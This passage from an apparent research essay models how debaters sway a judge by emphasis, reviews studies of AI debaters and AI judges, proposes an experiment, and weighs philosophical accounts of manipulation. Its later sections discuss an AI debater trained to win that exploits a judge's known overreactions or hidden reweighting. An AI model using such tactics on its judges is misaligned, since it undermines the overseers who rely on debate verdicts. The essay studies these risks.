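The verdict changes once k passes 1.5. As both sides add emphasis and k grows, the total approaches −0.5, the same total a judge would reach by weighting the other values equally and never considering the town centre. Which side this error favours depends on how the limit affects the neglected value. If the limit had been bad for the town centre, the same mechanism would have helped the limit's supporters.

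One objection is that the debater defending the limit has a motive to mention the town centre, because that debater is losing and the town centre also favours the limit. In a choice between two options, any value that bears on the choice favours one of them, so one debater always stands to gain from raising it. If the defender doubled the pull of both open space and the town centre, all three pulls would have doubled, and the total would be back at +0.17.

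The objection is good, but it holds only if the defender has time to double both pulls. If there is only time for one, doubling open space gives a total of −0.10 and doubling the town centre gives −0.20, so the defender does better to stick with open space, though they still lose. In this model, each debater does best by concentrating on whichever of their values contributes most to the judge's total, so secondary values drop out of the debate even if nobody intends to suppress them.

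Diminishing returns would change that. Suppose half a speech about open space multiplies its pull by 1.8, and the other half adds only 0.2 more. If the same holds for the town centre, the defender can divide the time, multiply both pulls by 1.8, and win with a total of about +0.05. Returns probably do diminish, since the extra articles on health insurance did not push opinions any higher. But a debater who has learned that weak frames can backfire may be reluctant to spend half a speech on cafés. Very small considerations are the least likely to come up because no single one would justify a sentence, even though ten of them worth +0.15 each would matter as much to the judge as the town centre.

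### Whether unmentioned considerations lose weight

The weights in the model add up to 1, so a neglected value has to lose weight when others gain it. Framing experiments seldom test whether people weigh values this way, because they usually measure only the values that the frames mention. Importance ratings are also a poor test, because participants can rate open space, housing and the town centre all at 0.9, and a value can keep its high rating while playing no part in the decision.

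If people answer from whatever comes to mind, a value that neither debater emphasises should lose influence. Suppose a judge has four considerations about open space, four about housing costs and two about the town centre, and decides on the basis of three drawn at random. The chance that at least one concerns the town centre is 53%. If the debaters ensure that the three include one about open space and one about housing costs, only one place is left for the other eight considerations, and the chance falls to 25%. The fall would be smaller for a judge who could keep more considerations in mind.

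Research on judgment outside politics suggests the same thing. In "Fault Trees" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was responsible. When the researchers left out major causes, participants should have moved those cases to a branch labelled as all other problems, but they moved far too few. The study measured how likely people thought each cause was, not how much weight they gave a value, but participants underrated the missing causes even though they had them in memory.

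Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt came closer to the question in 1988, when they asked people to weight the objectives in a decision, using an exercise designed to elicit the weights carefully. An objective received more total weight when the researchers divided it into several parts than when they presented it whole. Because the weights had to add up to a fixed sum, the undivided objectives lost weight. A debater who splits open space into several parts could have a similar effect. The opponent's natural reply would be to divide housing costs into rents, deposits and commuting, which would take still more weight from the town centre.

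Neither study used debates, and a judge who hears two opposing speeches may think harder than somebody filling in weights on a form. To estimate the size of the effect, researchers would need to collect choices instead of ratings. They could ask people to choose between many pairs of town plans that differ on all three values, let them hear a balanced debate about only two of the values, and then ask them to choose between further pairs. If the debate makes people give less weight to the third value, the town centre, plans that are good for it should win less often afterwards.

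## Emphasis in debates with AI debaters and AI judges

In the framing experiments described so far, people mostly read articles and messages that researchers had prepared. In an AI debate, a model writes the speeches and another model may judge them, and neither may behave as people do. Researchers have studied which values AI debaters appeal to, what makes the debaters persuasive, and what makes an AI judge change its verdict. Only one of these studies, an experiment on medical allocation, comes close to changing emphasis while keeping the facts fixed, and the others provide indirect evidence about the effect of emphasis.

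### How AI debaters spread their appeals

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* compared human debaters with five AI systems on 60 motions from Chinese debating competitions. Four were general models (GPT-5.4, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2), and the fifth, R-Debater, was built for debating. An AI annotator picked out the reasons in each speech and scored how strongly each appealed to ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. A value counted as active if it made up at least 5% of the debate's appeals. Human debates had 4.9 active values on average, and the AI systems' debates had between 5.4 and 5.6.

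The difference was clearer within single speeches, where the researchers measured spread by entropy:

entropy = −sum over values of (share of appeals × log of that share)

A speech that appeals to only one value has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the appeals spread more evenly across values. Human speeches averaged 1.25 and AI speeches 1.47 to 1.55. If the logarithms are natural, this is equivalent to a human speech dividing its appeals equally among 3.5 values and an AI speech among 4.3 to 4.7. Differences in length, repetition and the number of arguments did not explain the gap. Members of university debating teams, who did not know which debates were human, also rated the human ones as more focused.

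On motions about values, however, most of the difference between whole debates disappears. The AI figures here are averages over the five systems:

| Type of motion | Active values (human) | Active values (AI) | Entropy of whole debate (human) | Entropy of whole debate (AI) | Drift (human) | Drift (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 4.45 | 5.47 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Value | 5.25 | 5.49 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
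| Policy | 4.95 | 5.56 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Drift measures how much a side's mix of values changes from its first speech to its last. On value motions, human debaters changed their mix considerably, and all five AI systems changed theirs less. An AI debater may therefore be more likely to press the same values throughout. This could reflect a coherent case or a failure to respond to the opponent. The comparison is fairly rough because there was only one human debate per motion.

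If the best tactic is to concentrate on the value that contributes most, as in the model of the growth limit, a debater should not spread a speech over four or five values. But these systems had not been trained to win debates, and were prompted only to write a speech that advanced the assigned side and answered the opponent. Systems rewarded for winning might learn to concentrate on one value. The study also measured only the content of the speeches, not their effect on a judge's weights, so it did not test emphasis framing.

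### What makes an AI debater persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of value appeals more directly in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025). In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, chatbots tried to change participants' opinions on political issues. Some chatbots were told to concentrate on facts and evidence, and others to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts moved opinions by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for chatbots told only to persuade. Those told to use moral reframing did significantly worse than those told only to persuade.

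This fits Leeper and Slothuus's view that framing effects come mostly from information. But a chatbot that focuses on the listener's values probably gives fewer facts, so the experiment shows that value appeals are a poor substitute for facts but leaves open whether adding them to facts helps. The chatbots also had no opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, and in a debate an opponent could attack those claims. An appeal to a value such as open space gives an opponent less to refute, so it might do better relative to factual claims in a debate than in a chat.

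In 2025, Carro and colleagues had four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) argue both sides of moral and opinion questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their original stance. The researchers take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. If all five models think that obeying the law matters more than keeping a promise, a model that defends the law is both sincere and arguing before a judge who already agrees. Having each model argue both sides does not remove this problem. In the debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge reached 24 verdicts on each question and picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever argued for it. Random verdicts would give about 58%. And when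 GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant, which would be surprising if sincerity won debates by improving the arguments.

The judge's consistency may be the more useful result for understanding emphasis, because it suggests that on most of these questions the judge started too far from the threshold for the debaters to change its verdict. The study did not record which values the debaters stressed, so it can't show whether emphasis decided the verdicts on the other questions.

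When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. In the human experiments, later frames had an advantage partly because earlier ones had faded from memory, but this judge had the whole transcript. The second speaker could also answer the first in every round and had the last word, so the advantage may come from rebuttal and not from recency alone.

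### What moves an AI judge's verdict

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how 22 models respond to the details of a moral dilemma. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for the sake of something else, and wrote up to three variants of each. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and killing the gang's leader is the only way to save them. The consequentialist variant adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variant adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and the relational variant replaces the hostages with "your family."

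Most of the variants made a model between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The consequentialist variants had the largest average effect and the relational ones the smallest. Models that firmly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a judge that seems principled on plain cases is not necessarily harder to sway.

These variants change more than emphasis. Further crimes are a new consequence that would change a score in the weighted sum, and the original case did not involve a duty to one's own family. A good judge would take both into account. The emotional variant is closer to a change of emphasis, because anyone would assume that hostages are frightened, but the recording is still new information.

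Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, mostly young Europeans. People were the other way round from most of the models:

| Variant | Shift towards breaking the rule (people) | Order of average effect (models) |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 12.2 points | Smallest |
| Emotional | 10.5 points | Middle |
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points | Largest |

If this difference is real, debaters trained with an AI judge would learn to list benefits, while those trained with human judges would learn to talk about families and suffering. The evidence that models and people respond to different dilemmas is weaker. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but the correlations between its shifts and theirs were only 0.28 to 0.50. With 20 dilemmas or fewer, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant.

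Another approach is to look for patterns in the wording of existing dilemmas. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that fairness-related words were associated with more permissive verdicts in English and less permissive ones in Spanish. They did not vary the wording of the same dilemma, so the pattern may reflect what the dilemmas were about. Still, it suggests that results from testing emphasis in one language might not hold in another.

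### The same conflict told differently

A cleaner test of an AI judge keeps the conflict fixed and changes how somebody describes it, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and four other models decided who was at fault. The table shows how often a rewrite changed the verdict:

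| Model | Trivial edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Posts where repeated runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

A trivial edit might change the weather in the story. The point-of-view versions retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. A persuasion cue was a short addition such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing."

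The last column gives the share of posts on which three runs with the original text failed to agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it as a noise floor and conclude that trivial edits change verdicts no more often than chance. That floor is too high, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. For a post with two plausible verdicts, the chance that one new run departs is only a third to two-thirds of the chance that three runs disagree. So the noise in the other columns is probably nearer 3% to 5%, and even trivial edits may change some verdicts.

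Persuasion cues sometimes backfired. One man asked the forum whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, while a remark that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3. A debater who insists too much could backfire with an AI judge, as weak frames did with human readers.

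The large effect of point of view is harder to interpret because the models also received different instructions with those versions. Changing the instructions alone can have an effect of that size. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

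None of the rewrites stressed one value over another, so the study doesn't measure reweighting, but it does show that a test of emphasis has to keep the transcript's layout exactly the same. If moving an instruction can change a fifth of an AI judge's verdicts, a change in layout could also explain why a tenth of them changed after a speech about open space. Close cases need the most care, because verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time across the rewrites, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault.

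### Neutral and moralised wording

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, came closest to testing emphasis itself. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 which of two patients should have priority for treatment. In one version, treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years, so Person A's expected benefit was 0.5 years greater. After each model answered, the researchers gave it one more sentence about the patients' circumstances and asked again.

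The researchers compared neutral and moralised wordings for three kinds of circumstance. GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to Person B in 68% of runs when the sentence described their background as lower-income, and in 94% when it called the background disadvantaged. Describing a minority background as marginalised raised the figure from 61% to 92%. In all four models, the moralised description of race shifted the recommendation significantly more than the neutral one. Adding that a caregiver had "significant family responsibilities" made little difference to the average shift, perhaps because the word "caregiver" already implies them.

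Even this changes slightly more than emphasis. "Marginalised" implies that other people have treated someone's group unfairly, which "minority" does not, and the moralised sentence about income also described Person A as privileged. A judge could reasonably treat these as extra information. But the instructions told the models to focus on clinical considerations, so a judge that followed them closely should not have changed its answer much in either case. No opposing message argued for Person A.

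The effect of the extra sentence depended heavily on whether the model could see its earlier answer. With neutral wording, learning that Person B was a caregiver raised the rate at which GPT-5-mini recommended that patient by 81 percentage points when the conversation continued, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model asked the same question twice infers that the new sentence was added because it is important. People draw a similar inference from what a friend chooses to talk about. DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, often shifted more in fresh conversations.

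The researchers tested the moralised wording only in continuing conversations, so its effect on a judge that reads everything at once is unknown. The difference could matter a good deal in a debate, because a judge that gives a provisional verdict after every speech resembles the models that moved most, while a judge that reads the finished transcript and decides once is closer to a model in a fresh conversation.

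In smaller tests with the caregiver and income sentences, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift. The models that did shift did so less when the clinical difference between the patients was larger, and hardly at all in trial runs with a gap of five life years. Varying the gap can therefore be used to estimate how much weight a model gives a consideration. If a model gives priority to the caregiver when the gap is 0.5 life years but not when it is 1.25, it values care duties at somewhere between 0.5 and 1.25 life years. Repeating the test with moralised wording would show how much the wording changed that value, which is more informative than a count of switched verdicts.

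### Whether gains on factual questions carry over

The judges in those three studies did not hear a debate, but the judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study did. Debate helped the human judges in that study and had mixed results for the AI judges. Every question had a right answer. The researchers wrote ten questions on each of ten little-known topics, such as mirror life (synthetic organisms made of mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. For example, a judge might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or supported exploratory research. A judge who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably pick the second answer, and could learn from the debate that this was wrong.

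People who heard a debate gave 53 correct answers out of 92 afterward, up from 38 before, which is an encouraging but not large gain. Those who heard a single AI adviser finished at 48.8%, about nine points lower, but with groups of this size that gap could be due to chance.

The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is a little too strong, because some AI judges did improve. In one set of tests, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly among judges with the true belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and fell among those with the false one, from 13.1% to 8.1%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with no assigned belief, fell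 from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. If so, there is little reason to expect the same gain on a value question when the judge already knows the facts. A judge who has read a full briefing on the growth limit has no false belief for the debate to correct. Debate could still help by raising arguments about how much each value should count, but this experiment did not test that.

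Judges' confidence is less useful when there are no known correct answers to check it against. In the factual debates, people who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. A developer could therefore rely on the confident judgments and send the rest for further review. Nobody can run that check on value questions, and the health insurance experiment showed that reading more articles can make people more certain even when their opinions barely change.

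One finding might well carry over, because it concerns agreement rather than accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones. If a debater's emphasis changed how two of the three judges weighted their values, discussion might lead the third to agree with them without further argument from the debater.

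### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured the judge's weights before and after exposure to opposing emphasis frames with the facts held fixed. Gibson and colleagues compared wordings but had no opposing frame or human judges. Carro and colleagues had debaters oppose each other but did not control what they emphasised.

An experiment could combine these parts, starting with scripted speeches so that no debater can add a new fact. Human and AI judges would read the same briefing on the growth limit and answer a short quiz on it. Some would then read two neutral speeches. Others would read one neutral speech and one that emphasized either open space or housing costs. A last group would read two speeches that emphasized different values, with half the group reading them in each order. All the speeches would be the same length and use only facts and arguments from the briefing.

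Choices between pairs of town plans, as in the test suggested for the town centre, would measure the weights. A standard model of such choices is:

chance of choosing the first plan = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c × d))

Here d is the difference between the two plans' weighted totals, and c is how consistently the judge picks the plan with the higher total. The consistency term matters because a debate might make a judge more erratic without changing any weights. Suppose the growth limit has a total of −0.5 and leaving the rules alone has a total of zero. A judge with a consistency of 4 supports the limit 12% of the time. If a confusing debate lowers the consistency to 1, support rises to 38%, even though the weights haven't changed. Someone who looked only at the verdicts could mistake this for successful emphasis. Having the judge choose between many pairs of plans can distinguish the two effects. A judge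 who has become more erratic moves towards 50% on every pair, while a judge who has come to give open space more weight picks plans with more open space more often and plans with cheaper housing less often.

Measuring a judge's weights before the debate could itself affect the result, as the medical experiment suggests. The experimenter can easily avoid this with AI judges by measuring before and after the debate in separate conversations, so that the model never sees its earlier choices. Human judges will remember theirs, so a randomly chosen half should skip the first measurement. Comparing the two halves would show whether the first measurement changes the results of the second.

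The experiment would also need several AI models and several value questions. A thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate of how that model responds, but other models might respond differently. Emphasis might also barely change the weight a model gives to open space but greatly change the weight it gives to privacy or family duty.

A later version could replace the scripts with AI debaters that receive the same briefing, and a checker would reject any speech that adds a fact. Developers would test the debaters before and after training them to win. If training made the debaters concentrate on fewer values, and the judges' weights moved further as a result, that would be direct evidence that rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to change how judges weigh their values.

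## Whether reweighting is persuasion or manipulation

Politicians have long won votes by changing what a choice is about. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker described how Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State, stopped a 1970 plan to ship nerve gas from Okinawa to the north-west of the United States. Most senators represented other places and had little reason to care where the gas went. Magnuson argued that the shipment was connected to negotiations with Japan over Okinawa, and that going ahead would bypass the Senate's right to approve treaties. Senators who cared about that right voted with him.

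Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. He distinguished it from rhetoric because the people who change sides need not change what they want. His explanation came from voting theory. If voters compare options on a single scale, the option nearest the middle voter beats every other option. But if they compare options on two or more scales, a majority would usually prefer some alternative to whichever option is ahead. A losing politician can therefore often find another scale that splits the majority.

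A debater who faces a single judge has no majority to split but can do something similar by adding a consideration. A judge who gives equal weight to open space and housing costs, and none to anything else, opposes the growth limit. That judge would support the limit if the town centre counted equally too.

Magnuson did more than reweight, because he also led senators to believe that the shipment affected their treaty powers, which an opponent could have disputed. Riker also used "manipulation" without much disapproval, whereas most people who say that a debater manipulated a judge mean it as a criticism. It is harder to settle whether winning by emphasis alone deserves that criticism.

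### The argument that it is manipulation

The case against the debater has four premises:

1. The frame changes the judge's verdict.
2. It changes none of the judge's beliefs about the case.
3. An influence that changes a verdict without giving the judge a reason bypasses the judge's judgment.
4. Bypassing someone's judgment in this way is manipulation.

The argument also relies on an unstated step, that a speech which changes no belief about the case gives no reason.

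The debater's choice of emphasis decided the case if the judge would have opposed the limit had the debater spent the same time on something else. This test compares speeches, so it doesn't depend on what the judge thought beforehand, and it applies even to a judge as torn as Vincent Sartori, who someone might say had no verdict for the frame to change.

The claim about beliefs is easier to challenge, because real speeches nearly always change some belief, as the Danish newspaper articles did. A critic of the debater can respond by limiting the argument to speeches that use only facts the judge already knows. But such a speech can still give the judge a reason to weigh a value differently, as in the housing estate example, so the argument is wrong to assume that a reason requires a new fact. The critic then has to narrow the argument again, to emphasis that comes without such reasons.

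It is also odd to say that the debater bypasses the judge's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that hypnosis and subliminal advertising would bypass judgment if they worked as well as people imagine, but that nagging and guilt trips do not. A judge who has listened to a speech, thought about it and written a page of reasons has used their judgment. The critic can reply that manipulation can interfere with reasoning without bypassing it. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo describes it as exploiting people's ability to act on reasons to make them do it badly. Mere repetition fits both descriptions, because the judge deliberates but the result depends on how often the debater mentioned the fields.

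Finally, many influences that give no reason are not manipulation. People dress smartly for job interviews, although this tells the employer little about how they usually dress. Van Osselaer argues in *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, a reply to Sunstein's work on manipulation, that almost anything a marketer does, including ordering the information, affects which options or benefits stand out. If manipulation means a lack of reflection, he suggests, then "you can't not manipulate." A debater also has to put some point first.

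The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of excuse with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a debater cannot defend a choice of emphasis by saying that some emphasis was unavoidable. The example also exposes a gap in the four premises, because the shove is wrong on account of the man's aim, and the premises do not mention the debater's aim.

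### The argument that it is persuasion

The debater's defence is that the values belong to the judge, the emphasis is open to view, and an opponent can answer it.

A debater who dwells on open space may be appealing to a love of meadows the judge already has, but this can still be manipulation, just as Iago manipulated Othello through a capacity for jealousy that Othello already had. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while somebody nudges them, and that this creates its own danger, because the designer of the nudge can rely on their good reasoning to lead them to the designer's ends. Reweighting is therefore persuasion only if the weight, as well as the value, is the judge's own.

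The debater can reply that a judge with no settled weight for a value has none to override, and forms one by listening, as people usually do. That is fair, but it weakens the defence, because the verdict no longer reflects a ranking the judge brought to the debate. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about AI alignment, makes the general point that human goals are under-determined and easy to influence, so it is hard to find a principled line between giving counsel and manipulating.

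The judge can see what a debater emphasizes, because the transcript contains every word, but can't see which arguments the debater dropped or why it chose to talk about open space instead of floods. Still, a judge who knows that both debaters are trying to win can expect them to select what they argue, so calling ordinary selection a trick would be an exaggeration.

An open influence can still be harmful. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases of manipulation that the victim can see. In one, taken from Gorin, a worker openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that the colleague will miss a promotion. In another, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans for children and knows why the advertisements are appearing, but she begins to have doubts. A judge could likewise know that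 a debater keeps mentioning open space in order to win, and still give open space more weight.

The opponent's right of reply protects the judge, although competing debaters can still draw attention away from a value that neither mentions. A reply can reduce the harm an attempt at manipulation does, but it doesn't change what the debater was attempting. If Desdemona had answered each of Iago's insinuations as he made it, Othello might have spared her, but Iago would still have been trying to manipulate him.

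The defence is stronger if debate is treated as a contest with known rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games and sports may not be wrong at all, and a judge who agrees to hear two advocates has agreed to hear one-sided speeches. This answers a complaint made on the judge's behalf, but it is a weaker answer to the young families who will be unable to buy a house if the growth limit passes, because they never agreed to let a contest of emphasis decide whether it passes.

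### What the main accounts of manipulation require

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking what manipulation is separately from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. Most philosophical accounts address the first question.

Noggle's account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes reweighting almost exactly. He argues that a manipulator treats a person's beliefs, desires or emotions as levers and tries to move them further from their ideal settings. In his view, people ideally attend only to beliefs that are true and relevant, desire most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance.

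In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel are a couple who take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks. He wants her to give his preference more weight than it should have. He is not trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants.

Noggle judges what weight something ought to have by the speaker's own standard. He compares manipulation to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true. So someone who describes starving children vividly, to give their suffering the weight they think it deserves, is not manipulating anyone. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling." By the same reasoning, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, but adds that the racist's conduct may be worse than manipulation.

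His later paper, *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, judges a nudge by whether it makes a fact stand out more than its "true relevance and importance" warrant. That standard does not depend on the speaker's opinion, but it is hard to apply to a value question that has no true weighting.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under their definition, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Victims would also be partly responsible for preventing manipulation by being more alert. In a debate, a developer could eliminate manipulation by warning judges about emphasis, even if emphasis still swayed them just as much.

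Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement manipulative if it does too little to engage people's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." This definition fits many ordinary examples but leaves open how much engagement is enough. A debate engages the judge's reflection far more than an advertisement does, so much of what debaters do would probably not count as manipulation.

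Klenk asks instead what the influencer cares about. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons they have for it. He called this carelessness in his first papers, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference," because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. His account counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, which he accepts because he does not think all manipulation is wrong.

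### Four ways to move the same weight

Suppose a debater wants to change how much weight the judge of the growth limit gives a value, and can do it in one of four ways:

- *Open argument.* The debater defending the limit argues that open space should come first in this case, because the town can build houses later but cannot get a meadow back.
- *Silent selection.* The same debater talks only about open space and never mentions housing costs.
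- *Profile.* The debater has a profile of the judge's past decisions. It shows that the judge overreacts to anything about birds, giving them far more weight than the judge would defend when asked. The debater talks about skylarks.
- *Covert correction.* The judge has been neglecting housing costs by the judge's own standards. The debater opposing the limit notices, and keeps bringing up rents without saying why.

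The table applies each account to each case. The first column uses the broader idea of interfering with reasoning, because none of the four cases literally bypasses reasoning.

| Case | Interference with reasoning | Noggle (1996) | Hidden influence | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | Only if the debater thinks the weight is too high | No | No | Only if the debater is indifferent to reasons |
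| Silent selection | Unclear | Only if the debater thinks housing costs matter | Unclear | Probably not | Only if the debater is indifferent to reasons |
| Profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Covert correction | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the method |

The open argument looks like persuasion unless one asks whether the debater is sincere. It seems harsh to call the same words manipulation when an insincere debater uses them, since the judge can examine the argument either way. Sincerity matters when assessing the debater's conduct, but the quality of the argument matters more when deciding whether to trust the verdict.

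Silent selection is harder to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and his example is a charity that does not mention how much of its income goes on salaries. But donors rely on the charity for all the relevant information, while a judge hears from two debaters. A debater who leaves out housing costs misleads nobody if the opponent will spend ten minutes on them. Leaving out the town centre is more serious, because the opponent might not mention it either.

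The profile case comes closest to manipulation on every account. The debater may say only true things about skylarks, but it chooses them because it knows the judge reacts to them out of proportion. Appealing to a value the judge cares about a lot is different. A judge who loves birds, and on reflection thinks they should often decide planning cases, is not overreacting, and a debater who talks to that judge about skylarks is appealing to the judge's values as the judge already weighs them. The two speeches could be identical, so the difference is in what the profile contains and whether the judge would stand by the weight.

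The accounts differ most on covert correction. On Noggle's account it is a form of counselling, because the debater is moving the judge towards the weight it thinks is right. If hidden influence is enough to make something manipulation, covert correction is manipulation. On Klenk's account the answer depends on why the debater mentions rents. If the debater wants the judge to see a reason they have been missing, the correction is not manipulative. If the debater puts rents at the end only because judges remember endings, it resembles the well-meaning officials Klenk describes, who care whether people have reasons for a choice but not whether the method reveals those reasons.

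The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified overall, but it would still have been better to help her some other way. A debater nearly always has another way. For example, it could tell the judge, "In your last six cases you gave housing costs more weight than this." Covert correction would therefore seldom be excusable, even when well meant.

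The accounts also disagree about a case where a judge's reasons permit either verdict and a debater changes the verdict through repetition. Noggle proposed in a 2025 book that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and this judge has arguably made none. On Klenk's account, the debater still manipulated the judge if it did not care whether the repetition revealed a reason. Klenk's account seems to describe the case better, because the number of repetitions decided the outcome.

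Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds no adequate account of manipulation that builds on persuasion, deception or coercion. He thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, with clear cases at each end and no sharp boundary. The four cases fit that view quite well. Reweighting is not inherently persuasion or manipulation. An open argument about weight is close to the persuasion end and exploiting a known overreaction is close to the manipulation end. Where repetition falls between them depends on what the debater is trying to do.

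### Sincerity in a debater trained to win

An AI debater may not be trying to do anything in the sense these accounts require. Noggle's account requires the debater to have a view about how much open space should count. Carro and colleagues found that language models do rank some values fairly consistently. A researcher could ask a model for its view outside the debate and compare the answer with the view its arguments encourage in the judge.

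Suppose the model's own answer implies a weight of 0.5 on open space, and the judge starts at 0.2. If the model defends the growth limit, raising the judge's weight to 0.5 is counselling, and raising it further is manipulation. The limit wins only if the weight is above 0.6, so the model cannot win sincerely by changing the judge's weights. If the judge started at 0.65, a copy of the model arguing against the limit could win sincerely by bringing the weight below 0.6, towards the 0.5 it believes is right. When two copies agree on the weights and the facts, at most one of them can win by changing the judge's weights without being manipulative.

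However, the view a model states outside the debate may play no part in how it chooses its speeches, since training rewards the speeches that win. If the model applies no standard for how much open space should count while it writes, it cannot be trying to violate one, and on Noggle's account nothing it writes is manipulative, however effective. Noggle considers it an advantage that his account rules out unknowing manipulation, because it makes little sense to prohibit something people cannot tell they are doing. Since outsiders can rarely see intentions, he would also rather encourage people to feel guilty about manipulating than set up a system of blame. Neither point helps much with a language model. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely, but under Noggle's definition there is no such thing.

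Indifference is easier to attribute to a trained system. Klenk proposes testing a technology by asking whether its designers would have chosen the same method if it had not revealed reasons to the user. For a debater trained only to win, one can ask whether training would have kept a kind of speech if it had not revealed reasons to the judge.

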